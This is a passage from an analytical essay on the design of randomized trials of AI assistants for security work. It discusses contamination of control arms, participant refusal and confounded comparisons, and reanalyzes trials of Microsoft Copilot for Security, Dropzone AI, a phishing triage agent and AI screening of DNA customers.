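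Even with the third group, the trial could not have isolated ChatGPT's effect. That group would have lost online manuals and forums along with ChatGPT, and either loss could have made it perform worse. A group with R or Stata and internet access but no ChatGPT would have avoided this problem.

The trial also does not show that the two methods work equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the unadjusted difference in scores runs from −2.24 to 4.11, so ChatGPT's built-in analysis could be better by about four points, nearly a quarter of the scale, or worse by just over two. The result applies to the ChatGPT of 2024, whose basic statistical errors contributed to the low marks.

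### When control participants use AI anyway

If the researchers in Basel had kept their third group, they would have had to make sure that nobody in it opened ChatGPT. Control participants in an AI trial may have a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in the control arm of a drug trial usually can't get the new drug. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect far more cheating in AI trials for this reason, especially if the control arm has internet access.

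Such contamination dilutes the measured effect. Suppose AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 40, a true saving of 20 minutes. If 30% of the control arm secretly use AI and get its full benefit, the control average falls to 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 minutes. The treatment arm still averages 40 minutes, so the trial reports a saving of 14. In general, if a share c of the control arm gets the full benefit:

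measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

The formula applies to harm as well as benefit. If AI slowed people down by 20 minutes, the same contamination would make the slowdown look like 14 minutes.

Treatment participants who ignore the assistant dilute the result further. If a share u of the treatment arm and a share c of the control arm use AI, the measured difference is (u − c) times the effect of using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a METR trial that randomly assigned each programming task to allow or forbid AI. The researchers checked a sample of screen recordings and found that programmers had used AI on 3 of 54 tasks where it was forbidden (about 6%) and had not used it on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. AI use therefore differed by about 78 percentage points, so the trial would have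 measured about 78% of the effect of using AI.

Without screen recordings, researchers have to estimate c from indirect signs. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 31% of control participants left the web page during the task. Leaving the page is weak evidence of AI use, because 19% of the treatment group also left. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the control group. Another 7% had sudden jumps in word count, like those of treatment participants who pasted in text from their assigned assistant. If c were 13%, a true saving of 20 minutes would be measured as 17.4 minutes. The real rate could be higher, because anyone who copied AI text in small pieces may have escaped detection.

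The researchers call their main estimates conservative because contamination shrinks them. Whether underestimating the effect is the safer error depends on the decision. A security manager who underestimates an assistant may miss out on a useful product, but a government that underestimates how much AI helps attackers may allow the release of a dangerous one.

Deleting the results of control analysts who broke the rules and used AI does not solve the problem. If struggling analysts are the ones who turn to AI, deleting their results leaves a stronger control arm and makes AI look less helpful than it is. Moving them to the treatment arm makes the imbalance worse, because that arm then gains the weaker analysts. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a programming trial with 151 participants, did move one person who admitted using AI, after checking that the person's experience with AI matched the treatment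 group's. Moving one person hardly matters, but moving 30% of a control arm would undo the random assignment.

The usual solution is to analyse everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to and report the contamination rate beside the result. A reader can then correct for dilution by dividing the 14 minutes by 0.7, which gives the true 20. This correction assumes that the people who cheated benefit from AI as much as everyone else. Suppose instead that they save 40 minutes each, while the others save about 11. The average saving is still 20 minutes, but the trial would measure only 8, and the correction would raise this to about 11.

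AI use in the control arm counts as contamination only if the researchers meant to keep AI out. If the control was current practice and the 30% who used AI were working as usual, 14 minutes would be the correct result.

Participants in the control arm can also benefit from AI without using it. For example, an analyst in the treatment arm might save an AI-written log search in the team's shared library, and a colleague in the control arm might then run it. Paskov and colleagues call this a spillover and note that it is most likely where people work closely together, as SOC analysts do.

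### AI inside search engines and security software

A control participant who follows every rule may still encounter AI, because search engines now show AI-written summaries and many web pages contain AI-written text. Some researchers ban the summaries explicitly. *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) studied ten programmers and did not allow the five working without AI to use AI overviews in web searches.

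Others try to recreate an earlier internet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, includes preliminary advice on uplift trials. It cites Anthropic's use of a control arm with "2023 level online resources", which aims to exclude the influence of AI. But it notes that parts of the internet had already changed by 2025, so researchers may have to block particular search engines and websites. The label "2023 level" is also imprecise, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and an accurate copy of the 2023 internet would include it.

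Defender trials should block AI features in the control arm but leave current information available. Restricting the control arm to material from a fixed year, such as 2023, at least gives attacker trials a stable reference point as the web changes, but it suits defenders badly. An analyst who investigates an attack on a flaw discovered last month needs last month's security advisories and current lists of malicious addresses. A 2023 cutoff would remove these along with the AI, so the measured uplift would include the value of up-to-date information.

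AI features are increasingly part of security tools. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that the SIEM software now writes database queries, so users need no technical knowledge. Blocking chatbot websites would not disable this feature. Researchers who want a control arm without AI assistants must switch off such features in each tool or accept them as part of the control.

### Keeping AI out of the control arm

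The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested issuing restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and monitoring what participants do. To limit spillovers, they also suggested scheduling the two arms at different times or recruiting people who do not know each other. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends deciding in advance what counts as compliance, for example using the assigned AI tool on more than 80% of tasks, and checking whether one arm breaks the rules more often than the other.

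These measures work best in a single supervised session. In a trial lasting weeks, participants can consult a chatbot at home, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, and a restricted laptop won't prevent that. A long trial in a real SOC would be more realistic than an afternoon of test cases, but harder to keep free of AI.

Some trials could therefore use an amnesty period, in which researchers invite participants to admit after the trial that they broke the rules and promise not to penalise them. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed this as a way to identify data to exclude. It may be more valuable as a way to estimate c, which lets researchers correct for dilution without excluding anyone's data. Participants need to trust the promise, and an analyst whose employer bans chatbots may not admit to using one even if the researchers say it won't affect payment.

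Bonuses for good results encourage participants to try as hard as they would in real work, but they also give control participants a reason to cheat. Paying for time instead weakens that temptation, though some people may then put in less effort. McCaslin and colleagues add that some violations come from carelessness or unclear instructions, which are easier to fix. An analyst told only "no AI" may not know whether the rule covers autocomplete, translation tools and search summaries, so a list of permitted and forbidden features is clearer.

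### People who refuse to work without AI

Safeguards within a trial cannot correct for people who decline to join it. After its first trial, which found that AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, METR began a larger one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR again randomized whether they could use AI on each one. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of programmers were unwilling to take part if they had to do half their work without AI.

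Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI could help most.

Suppose ten analysts each take 60 minutes per case without AI. AI saves eight of them 15 minutes per case and the other two 40, an average of 20 minutes. If the two who benefit most refuse to join, the trial will measure an average saving of 15 minutes. Randomly assigning the other eight won't fix this, because it doesn't make them typical of the profession. Researchers also can't correct for refusals as they can for contamination, because the trial has no data on how much the people who refused would have gained.

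In METR's raw estimates, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures probable lower bounds on the speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, supports this view. It estimates a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If the tasks that programmers held back resembled these, including them would have raised the average speedup.

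AI's popularity was probably not the only reason programmers refused to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away people who would have tolerated working without AI for more money. Some programmers who did join abandoned tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to that condition. Unlike refusal to join, abandoning tasks makes the two conditions unequal. If people give up on the hardest tasks when they have to work without AI, the tasks they finish are easier, and working without AI looks faster than it is.

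METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout. This would reduce bias from which tasks are included, but METR expects it to increase bias from who takes part, since half the participants would have to give up AI completely.

Alerts reach SOC analysts in a queue, so unlike METR's programmers, analysts cannot hold back the tasks they would rather do with AI. A manager could randomize which alerts analysts handle with the assistant. But if the manager also makes participation compulsory, analysts who would have refused to join may secretly use AI on the alerts they are supposed to handle without it, replacing selection with contamination. Recruiting only analysts who do not yet use AI would avoid taking a tool away from anyone, but it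 would also exclude early adopters, who may be the people AI helps most.

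## Giving both arms the same tools

An add-on trial of an AI assistant gives both arms the same tools and only the treatment arm the assistant, like the add-on drug studies described earlier. In a replacement trial, the treatment arm uses a new product instead of the control arm's tools, so the trial measures the effect of switching products, and AI may account for only part of that effect. Researchers have run both kinds of trial with security staff. A study of DNA-order screening fits neither design because it compared AI with human screeners instead of giving the AI to some of them.

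### What a replacement changes besides the AI

An AI product for investigating security alerts usually differs from older software in several ways. It has a language model that interprets the evidence and writes a conclusion. It also collects the evidence automatically, whereas an analyst with older tools might open four programs and type a query into each. It may show everything on one screen and search databases that the older tools can't reach. Any of the last three changes could save time without the model.

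Suppose researchers could measure the average time per alert in four groups, with these invented results:

| | Analyst collects the evidence | Software collects the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 minutes | 26 minutes |
| AI | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |

A replacement trial includes only the 40-minute and 20-minute groups, so it measures a saving of 20 minutes. Automatic collection would have saved 14 of those minutes without any AI. A team should expect the AI to save 10 minutes if its analysts collect evidence themselves, and 6 if its software already does. The separate savings of 14 and 10 minutes add up to more than 20 because the AI and the automatic collection partly save the same minutes, so there is no single correct way to divide the 20 minutes between them.

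If the new product replaces the old software, the treatment arm also loses anything the old software did well, so the trial measures the gain from the new product minus that loss. In an add-on trial, participants who find the assistant useless can go back to the shared tools, although they may have lost time trying it.

A replacement trial is the right comparison for a manager who would remove the old system, since the organisation would be buying the whole bundle. Few security teams would remove it, because an AI investigator needs the alerts that the old software raises.

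### Copilot added to Microsoft Defender

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports two add-on trials that Microsoft ran of its own AI assistant. All participants used the same version of Defender XDR, Microsoft's software for detecting and investigating attacks, and a random half also had Copilot inside it. The researchers had loaded Defender with two sample attacks. In one, an intruder moved between machines, ran scripts and spread ransomware. In the other, an intruder took over an email account, sent fraudulent messages from it and deleted the evidence.

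Participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the attacker's scripts did, what had happened in the incident and how to respond. They also wrote a summary of the incident, which an AI grader checked for 15 key facts.

The October 2023 trial tested 149 novices from the freelance site Upwork, who needed no security expertise (Edelman, 2024, *Selected Copilot Experiments*). The second trial, in December 2023 and January 2024, tested 147 security professionals from a staffing agency that serves large companies, 110 of whom had at least five years' experience.

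| Average score | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions (out of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Script analysis (out of 5) | 2.87 | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
| Incident report (out of 5) | 2.88 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Response (out of 5) | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| Key facts in the summary (out of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

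Copilot raised the novices' overall accuracy by 35% and the professionals' by 7% (p = 0.04). The novices improved on all three sets of questions, but the professionals improved only on script analysis.

The gains in the written summaries are harder to interpret. Participants with Copilot could paste in the summary it generated, and the grader counted key facts without checking for false statements. The scores may therefore mostly reflect how many facts Copilot's summary contained.

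Comparing speed was also difficult, because many novices without Copilot gave up and guessed or left questions blank, which takes little time. The researchers therefore used the control arm to estimate how time increased with accuracy, and predicted how long control participants would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy. They compared this prediction with the time the Copilot group took. By this method, Copilot saved novices 25.9% of their time and professionals 23.1%.

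The estimate for novices is less certain. Control participants who took longer and scored higher may have been more diligent, so the others might not have reached the same accuracy by working longer. For the professionals, the two arms were close in accuracy, so the method had less to correct.

On the response questions, professionals with Copilot were 26.3% slower. Edelman and colleagues suggest this was because the task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Microsoft's summary for customers, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, lists the time saved on the other three tasks but omits this slowdown.

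The researchers excluded anyone who scored lower than random guessing would. If more people gave up in the control arm, this rule probably removed more of that arm's weakest results and made Copilot look less helpful than it was. Decisions about data cleaning and grading can also change the results. Edelman's slides from May 2024 give the novices' accuracy gain as 44%, while the white paper gives 35%. The higher figure probably comes from a draft that predates the researchers' revised criteria.

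### Whether participants knew Defender

Giving both arms Defender made the comparison fair, but it did not guarantee that the control arm was well equipped, because specialised software helps only people who know how to use it. The researchers gave everyone an introduction to Defender, but a novice who has just learned where to find an alert can't use the software as a trained analyst would. The novice trial therefore shows what Copilot adds for beginners using a professional tool.

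The control arm for the professionals was not a proper ordinary-tools control. Security professionals routinely use dozens of tools, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that "we gave them none of their standard tools". The professionals had only Defender and, in the treatment arm, Copilot. Some may have used Defender at work, but the white paper reports only their years of experience and job level, not how well they knew the product.

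The control scores suggest that much of the professionals' expertise went unused or unmeasured. Without Copilot, professionals outscored novices by 1.92 points out of 15 overall, but by only about a quarter of a point out of 5 on both the incident report and the response questions. Their summaries also contained fewer key facts. The comparison is loose because the two groups were in separate trials, and experienced analysts may write more concisely. Still, one would expect scores like these if unfamiliar software held the professionals back, or if the questions required little expertise.

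Copilot might help regular Defender users less, because some of its benefit may come from finding information they could already find themselves. It might also help them more, because they could ask better questions and notice its mistakes sooner. Researchers could find out by recording how long each participant has used Defender and reporting the effect separately for experienced users.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) classes Microsoft's trial of Security Copilot as production evidence from a vendor or preprint, a grade below peer-reviewed studies with analysts. That grade is generous, because the participants investigated sample attacks in an environment built for the experiment.

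### Add-on trials with other tools allowed

Microsoft's later trials gave the control arm more freedom. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) tested 181 freelancers on diagnosing sign-in problems, interpreting device policies and troubleshooting devices. Both arms had Microsoft's administration software and could search the web and use other AI tools, but only the treatment arm had Copilot. Afterwards, 25% of control participants said they had used AI for the task, mostly ChatGPT.

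Copilot raised the average score from 5.18 to 6.97 out of 11, a gain of about 35%, and reduced the time taken by about 30% after adjustment for accuracy. The control arm could use AI freely, so these gains are in addition to any help ChatGPT gave. The trial's control arm was therefore closer to current practice than those in the Defender trials, although participants worked in a simulated small organisation rather than their own workplaces.

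*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) used the same approach with 162 freelance identity administrators, who set the rules for who can sign in to an organisation's systems and under what conditions. The treatment arm could see suggestions from an AI agent that checks those rules for gaps and overlaps. Administrators with the agent were 48% more accurate and needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy.

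The largest gain was in spotting which recommended security rules the organisation lacked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.15 without the agent and 0.46 with it. Participants in the control arm found this task very hard even though they could use the web and other AI, and it is exactly the task the agent does.

The paper's introduction describes the control arm as working "unaided", but according to its methods section, control participants could use any other tools, including AI. The 48% is therefore a gain over whatever help they chose to use, though a reader who relied on the introduction would take it as a gain over working without AI.

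An add-on can combine several changes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that both reorders the queue of reported emails and explains its verdicts. According to Microsoft's customer summary, Copilot for Security draws on global threat intelligence as well as the organisation's own data, so the treatment arm may have gained information along with a language model.

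### Dropzone AI in place of GuardDuty and Sentinel

A trial by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, shows how many differences between arms a replacement design can combine. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports results for 148 people with varying experience in security operations and incident response. The researchers randomly assigned them to investigate two simulated alerts with or without Dropzone AI, a product that investigates alerts automatically. Dropzone AI's maker supported the project but, according to the Alliance, had no influence on its content.

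One alert concerned unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage. The other concerned a series of failed logins, which suggested that someone was trying stolen passwords. The control arm used Amazon's threat-detection service GuardDuty and Microsoft's SIEM software Sentinel, while the treatment arm used Dropzone AI. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives these figures from the report:

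| Outcome | Cloud storage alert | Failed-login alert |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved with Dropzone AI | 45% | 61% |
| Accuracy with GuardDuty and Sentinel | 86% | 81% |
| Accuracy with Dropzone AI | 97% | 85% |

In a press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) instead describes the treatment arm as 22% more accurate on the first alert and 29% more accurate on the second. The percentages in the table give smaller differences, about 13% on the first alert (97 vs. 86) and 5% on the second (85 vs. 81). The larger gain is also on the first alert in the table but on the second in the press release. The two sets of figures probably measure different things, such as correct verdicts and scores on a more detailed rubric, so a security manager shouldn't expect 29% more correct verdicts.

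The researchers also scored how many of seven key steps each investigation covered. This completeness score fell by 29% in the control arm and by 16% in the treatment arm as participants kept working. The Alliance interprets the smaller fall as resistance to fatigue, although some of the decline may have come from differences between the two alerts.

The time savings are large, but they do not show how much the language model contributed. Dropzone AI (2025) describes its product as "autonomously investigating alerts on behalf of human team members". Analysts in the treatment arm could start from an investigation the software had already done, while those in the control arm had to find the relevant records, connect them and write up the result. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the model's reasoning with the effects of automatic evidence collection, a new interface and ready-made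 text. A script that runs the same searches for every alert might achieve some of the 45% to 61% saving.

A team that bought Dropzone AI would probably keep GuardDuty and Sentinel. Its analysts could use them to check the AI's conclusions, which might catch more errors but would take extra time. An add-on trial would measure both effects.

### AI and human checks on DNA customers

In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could gather the information a synthesis company needs to judge the customer behind a flagged DNA order. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and paired each with a simulated order.

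For each profile, a screener had to check the customer's affiliation, the type of institution, the email domain and any sanctions, and flag any problems. The screener also had to find earlier work by the customer or institution that could explain the order. Five AI models did the full set of checks twice, once with web search alone and once with web search and three specialised databases: the US government's consolidated sanctions list, the biomedical literature index Europe PMC and the researcher registry ORCID. Two of the paper's authors were the human screeners, and each checked about half the profiles.

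The best AI configuration, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the databases, passed 89.8% of the tests, compared with 79.7% for the humans. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), a summary of the preprint, reports these rates as 90% and about 80%. But the overall rates average four measures, including whether the screener cited reliable sources and whether those sources supported the claims. Gemini was right 90.2% of the time on the most important decision, whether to flag a customer, and the humans were right 89.0% of the time, a difference of about two flags over four checks on 41 customers.

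The study could reliably detect only differences in flag accuracy of at least 10 to 14 percentage points, so it does not establish that AI and humans are equally accurate. The scoring also penalised some sensible human shortcuts. A screener who found an institution on a sanctions list might skip the remaining checks, and the researchers counted those empty answers as failures.

The paper lists the databases available to the AI models, but its main text doesn't list those the human screeners used. This omission matters because the same Gemini model passed only 83.7% of the tests with web search alone. If the humans also had only web search, Gemini's lead with equal tools is 4 points, and the other 6 points came from the databases. If the humans searched the same databases, its lead with equal tools is the full 10 points.

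With the databases, however, the models ran fewer web searches and more often missed patents and news articles about customers in industry. The databases helped most with sanctions checks, because search engines don't usually index sanctions lists.

Acelas and colleagues estimate that human screening cost $14.04 per customer, based on 15.6 minutes at $54 an hour. The AI process cost $1.18, of which Gemini accounted for about 10 cents. The other $1.08 paid for a person to spend just over a minute reading the report and deciding what to do with the order. If careful review took five minutes, the total would be $4.60, about a third of the cost of human screening.

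The researchers measured accuracy before this review, so the study reports the cost of AI plus a reviewer but not their combined accuracy. A reviewer might correct the AI's errors or approve them without noticing. In a small separate test with a fabricated customer, eight of the ten AI configurations confused a fake company with a real one that had a nearly identical web address. Nobody tested whether a reviewer would catch the mistake in a minute.

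This study does not provide a randomised estimate of the effect of AI assistance, because no human screener gathered information with AI and the researchers did not randomly assign people to work with or without it. Every AI configuration and the human pair covered the same 41 customer profiles, so the gap between the AI and human results can't be due to one side having easier customers. But the human result depends on only two people, neither of whom was a professionally trained screener.

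Both people in the human baseline knew the field, one from developing screening standards and tools and the other from building compliance software. But they worked from an earlier version of the instructions, while the researchers had repeatedly refined the AI's prompts on ten practice profiles. Acelas and colleagues expect trained screeners to do better than this baseline.

### Arms that would separate AI from data access

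Each study needs at least one more group to show how much of the gain comes from AI and how much from easier access to information.

| Study | Missing arm |
|---|---|
| Copilot for Security | Defender plus the threat intelligence that Copilot draws on, in searchable form, without Copilot |
| Dropzone AI | GuardDuty and Sentinel plus the records that Dropzone AI collects, without its conclusions or report |
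| DNA customer checks | Human screeners with automatic results from the same databases, without an AI report |

For Copilot, the missing third arm would give analysts Defender and the extra information without the AI. Comparing it with plain Defender would show the value of the information, and comparing it with the Copilot arm would show what the AI adds once analysts have that information. The professionals' trial would also need a version in which both arms have the analysts' usual tools, because a third arm inside Defender cannot show how Copilot fits into their normal work.

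For the same subtraction to work in the Dropzone AI study, the treatment arm would also need to keep GuardDuty and Sentinel. Otherwise, analysts in the missing arm would have tools that the treatment arm lacks. The researchers must then decide whether the AI or a fixed script selects the evidence. If the AI selects it, showing the missing arm the records it chose gives that arm some of the AI's help. If a script does, the AI's skill in choosing evidence counts towards the AI's effect. The script is the better choice for a team deciding whether it needs AI at all.

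*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes similar comparisons for a different security assistant. The same analysts would do matched tasks with queries they write themselves, with ready-made query templates, with AI alone and with the full system. The template condition would show how much time analysts could save without AI. Because each analyst would work in all four conditions, differences in skill between analysts would affect the results less. Analysts could still carry AI-written queries over into later tasks, so the researchers should vary the order of the conditions.

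The DNA study needs a second new arm, in which human screeners have both the automatic database results and an AI report. A synthesis company could randomly assign each flagged order to ordinary screening, screening with automatic database results, or screening with those results and an AI report. Every screener would handle orders in all three arms, so a fast or careful screener would affect each arm about equally. The company would record the total time and the final decision to ship, reject or ask for more documents. It would also include some orders from fabricated customers, so that it knew the right decision for at least part of the sample.

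## Separating the assistant from simpler automation

An AI assistant often does work that cheaper software could also do, such as sorting a queue so that analysts see the most dangerous items first. If the control arm gets an unsorted queue, the AI's measured benefit includes the whole benefit of sorting. Microsoft's trial of its Phishing Triage Agent allows a partial correction because one of its three arms had the agent's sorting without its verdicts or explanations.

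### The trial and its three arms

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. Many companies give staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and analysts then decide which reports are real attacks, a job called triage. Staff reports are valuable. Althobaiti et al. (2021) cite a finding that staff, not automated monitoring, revealed 63% of highly disruptive breaches. But most reported emails are harmless.

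Bono started with 93 randomly chosen emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 (11.8%) malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly. To see how analysts would respond to mistakes, Bono introduced some errors by reversing the agent's verdict on certain emails and attaching to each an explanation written for a different but similar email.

Each of 167 professional analysts then triaged 25 emails. Five were malicious: four that the agent had flagged and one that it had supposedly cleared. The other 20 were harmless, and the agent had supposedly flagged one of them. The trial randomly assigned the analysts to three arms:

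| Arm | Analysts | Order of emails | Agent's verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | The five flagged emails first | Hidden, with no mention of AI |
| Aware | 56 | The five flagged emails first | Shown, with the agent's usual accuracy |

For each email, every analyst could open the same evidence folder, which held a screenshot, the full text, a list of links, and pictures of the linked pages. Faster and more accurate analysts were paid more, and a correct answer on a malicious email earned four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

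### Where the factor of 6.5 comes from

The paper's headline is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many true positives per minute, a true positive being a malicious email that the analyst correctly identifies. For the control arm, Bono calculates the rate over the whole queue:

control rate = p × r ÷ [p × t₁ + (1 − p) × t₂]

Here p is the share of emails that are malicious, r is the share of malicious emails that control analysts catch, and t₁ and t₂ are the average times they spend on a malicious and a harmless email. The top line is catches per email read, and the bottom line is minutes per email read.

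The rate for the Aware arm covers only the flagged emails:

agent rate = π × a ÷ [π × T₁ + (1 − π) × T₂]

The agent's precision, π, is the share of flagged emails that are malicious. Of those malicious emails, analysts correctly confirm a share *a*. T₁ and T₂ are the average times analysts spend on malicious and harmless flagged emails, respectively. The productivity factor is the agent rate divided by the control rate.

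The published averages roughly illustrate this. Control analysts spent 1.9 minutes on a malicious email and 2.4 on a harmless one, and they caught 82% of the malicious emails that the agent had flagged. The paper labels these times as seconds, but they must be minutes, because the whole queue took 56.9 on the same scale and nobody could examine 25 folders of evidence in under a minute.

With 11.8% of emails malicious, a control analyst has to read about 8.5 emails to encounter one attack. Control analysts also miss some attacks, so each catch takes them about 24 minutes. Analysts in the Aware arm spent 2.8 minutes on a malicious email and confirmed 88% of those the agent had flagged, so each catch takes 3.2 minutes if every flagged email is malicious. The ratio of the two times is about 7.6, somewhat above the published 6.5, probably because the published averages are rounded and combine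 emails that the full calculation treats separately.

The saving therefore comes from skipping harmless emails. Across the full queue of 25, the Aware arm took 50.5 minutes and the control arm 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

Every analyst in the trial triaged all 25 emails. Bono then calculated what would have happened if analysts in the Aware arm had seen only the flagged emails and the agent's verdict had stood for the rest. This matches how the product works. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent closes reports it judges to be false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. But an analyst who spends every shift on emails that are nearly all malicious may start to approve the agent's verdicts without looking, and a trial in which each analyst triages one mixed queue of 25 can't detect that.

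The formula also leaves out the agent's recall, the share of malicious emails it flags. An agent that flagged only the most blatant attacks and closed the rest unread could score as well or better on catches per minute.

Microsoft's marketing omits the time unit. Pinkston (2025), in *Microsoft Ignite 2025*, lists the result as "Identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". The difference per email was small and not statistically significant. The Aware arm caught 88% of the malicious emails that the agent had flagged, and the control arm caught 82%.

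### What the agent's sorting contributed

Bono also applied the short-queue calculation to the Blind arm, and credits 83% of the gain to the shortened queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. A factor of 6.53 is a gain of 5.53 over the control arm. If the shares add up, the shortened queue accounts for 4.59 of that gain, so the shortened queue alone would give a factor of about 5.59. Verdicts and explanations would then multiply the rate by a further 1.17 (6.53 ÷ 5.59).

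That last figure is approximate. The paper also calculates the shares for a less accurate agent and for a queue with more malicious emails, and the same arithmetic on those shares gives ratios between 1.11 and 1.21. The share of malicious emails should not affect this ratio, because it compares the Aware arm with the Blind arm and the control arm's queue cancels out. A fair reading is that verdicts and explanations produce a gain of 10% to 20%.

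Even that gain may not depend entirely on a language model. Analysts in the Aware arm learned which emails the agent had flagged, how often its flags were right and why it had flagged each email. An ordinary filter could supply flags and an accuracy rate. The trial had no arm that gave analysts flags without written explanations, so we can't tell from it how much the explanations helped.

The fixed order of the emails complicates another finding. Analysts in the Aware arm spent 53% more time on malicious emails than control analysts did (2.8 minutes against 1.9, with the percentage calculated from unrounded times), and Bono concludes that the agent led them to shift their attention to real threats. But four of their five malicious emails were always among the first five they saw, when they were still getting used to the task, whereas malicious emails could appear anywhere in the control arm.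 The Blind arm's results suggest that position mattered. Its analysts saw no verdicts, yet the published shares imply that they needed roughly four minutes per catch on the flagged emails, compared with about 2.3 minutes of reading time per catch on malicious emails in the control arm.

The Blind arm gives an upper limit on what sorting can achieve, so the 5.6 does not estimate what simple automation can do. The agent itself produced the Blind arm's order, and the calculation assumes that it made no mistakes. A simpler filter would let through more harmless emails, miss some malicious ones, or both. The agent's value depends on how close an ordinary filter comes to that limit.

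### Giving the control arm an ordinary filter

In the formula, p is the share of emails in the control arm's queue that are malicious. A filter that removes harmless emails raises p, so the same formula can roughly estimate how the agent would compare with analysts who have a filter. Bono reports the factor for several values of p to show how the result would vary between organisations, and those figures can also be used for this estimate. The right-hand column below applies this rough method to the published averages.

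| Share of control arm's queue that is malicious | Published factor | Rough method |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (no filter) | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 2.0 to 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 50% | – | 1.6 |

In the last row, half of the emails that pass the filter are malicious. Control analysts need about 5.2 minutes per catch instead of 24, while analysts with the agent still need 3.2. The agent's advantage shrinks from more than 7 times to about 1.6 times, though neither the agent nor the analysts have changed.

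These numbers are only illustrative. The rough method gives results 11% to 16% above the published ones in the first two rows, which suggests that 1.6 is slightly too high. Two other problems create bias in the opposite direction. The harmless emails that get past a filter would look more like phishing than the average report, so analysts would probably take longer on them and make more mistakes. And if analysts are slow at the start of a queue, the averages for the Aware arm are inflated.

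Filters without language models could plausibly produce a queue in which about 50% of the emails are malicious. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a statistical system that clusters similar alerts from laptops and servers. On tens of millions of customer alerts, it improved the signal-to-noise ratio sixfold. If a filter did the same for the trial's 11 malicious and 82 harmless emails, 45% of the remaining queue would be malicious. *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (2022) reports that a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, removed 208 of 251 false alarms from a network-monitoring product while keeping 98% of the real threats. At those rates, 43% of the remaining emails would be malicious. Both systems handle other kinds of alert, and reported emails may be harder or easier to sort.

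*Automatically triage phish submissions in Microsoft Defender for Office 365* (Hohayaty, 2021) also provides direct evidence for email. In it, Microsoft's own security team describes cutting its caseload of reported phishing by more than 40% with an older automated-investigation feature. If a filter removed 40% of the trial's emails, all of them harmless, the malicious share would rise from 12% to 20% and the published factor would fall from 6.5 to 4.0. The trial's emails also came from Microsoft, but the trial paper doesn't mention whether the older feature had already removed some reports before sampling.

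In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied a company where more than 21,000 employees had a reporting button. Over 15 months, employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the study's phishing exercises. A second anti-phishing filter checked the reports, leaving only 689 for people to decide, or about 1.5 a day. People overturned the filter's decision 50 times. Of all the reports, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, so the filter saved the staff a lot of reading before language models were in common use. Lain and colleagues treated the filter's decisions as correct unless the IT department had changed them, so the study may not reveal attacks that the filter cleared and nobody checked.

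### Accuracy and the agent's mistakes

Bono also reports that the agent improved accuracy by 77%, as measured by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The control arm averaged 0.53 and the Aware arm 0.93.

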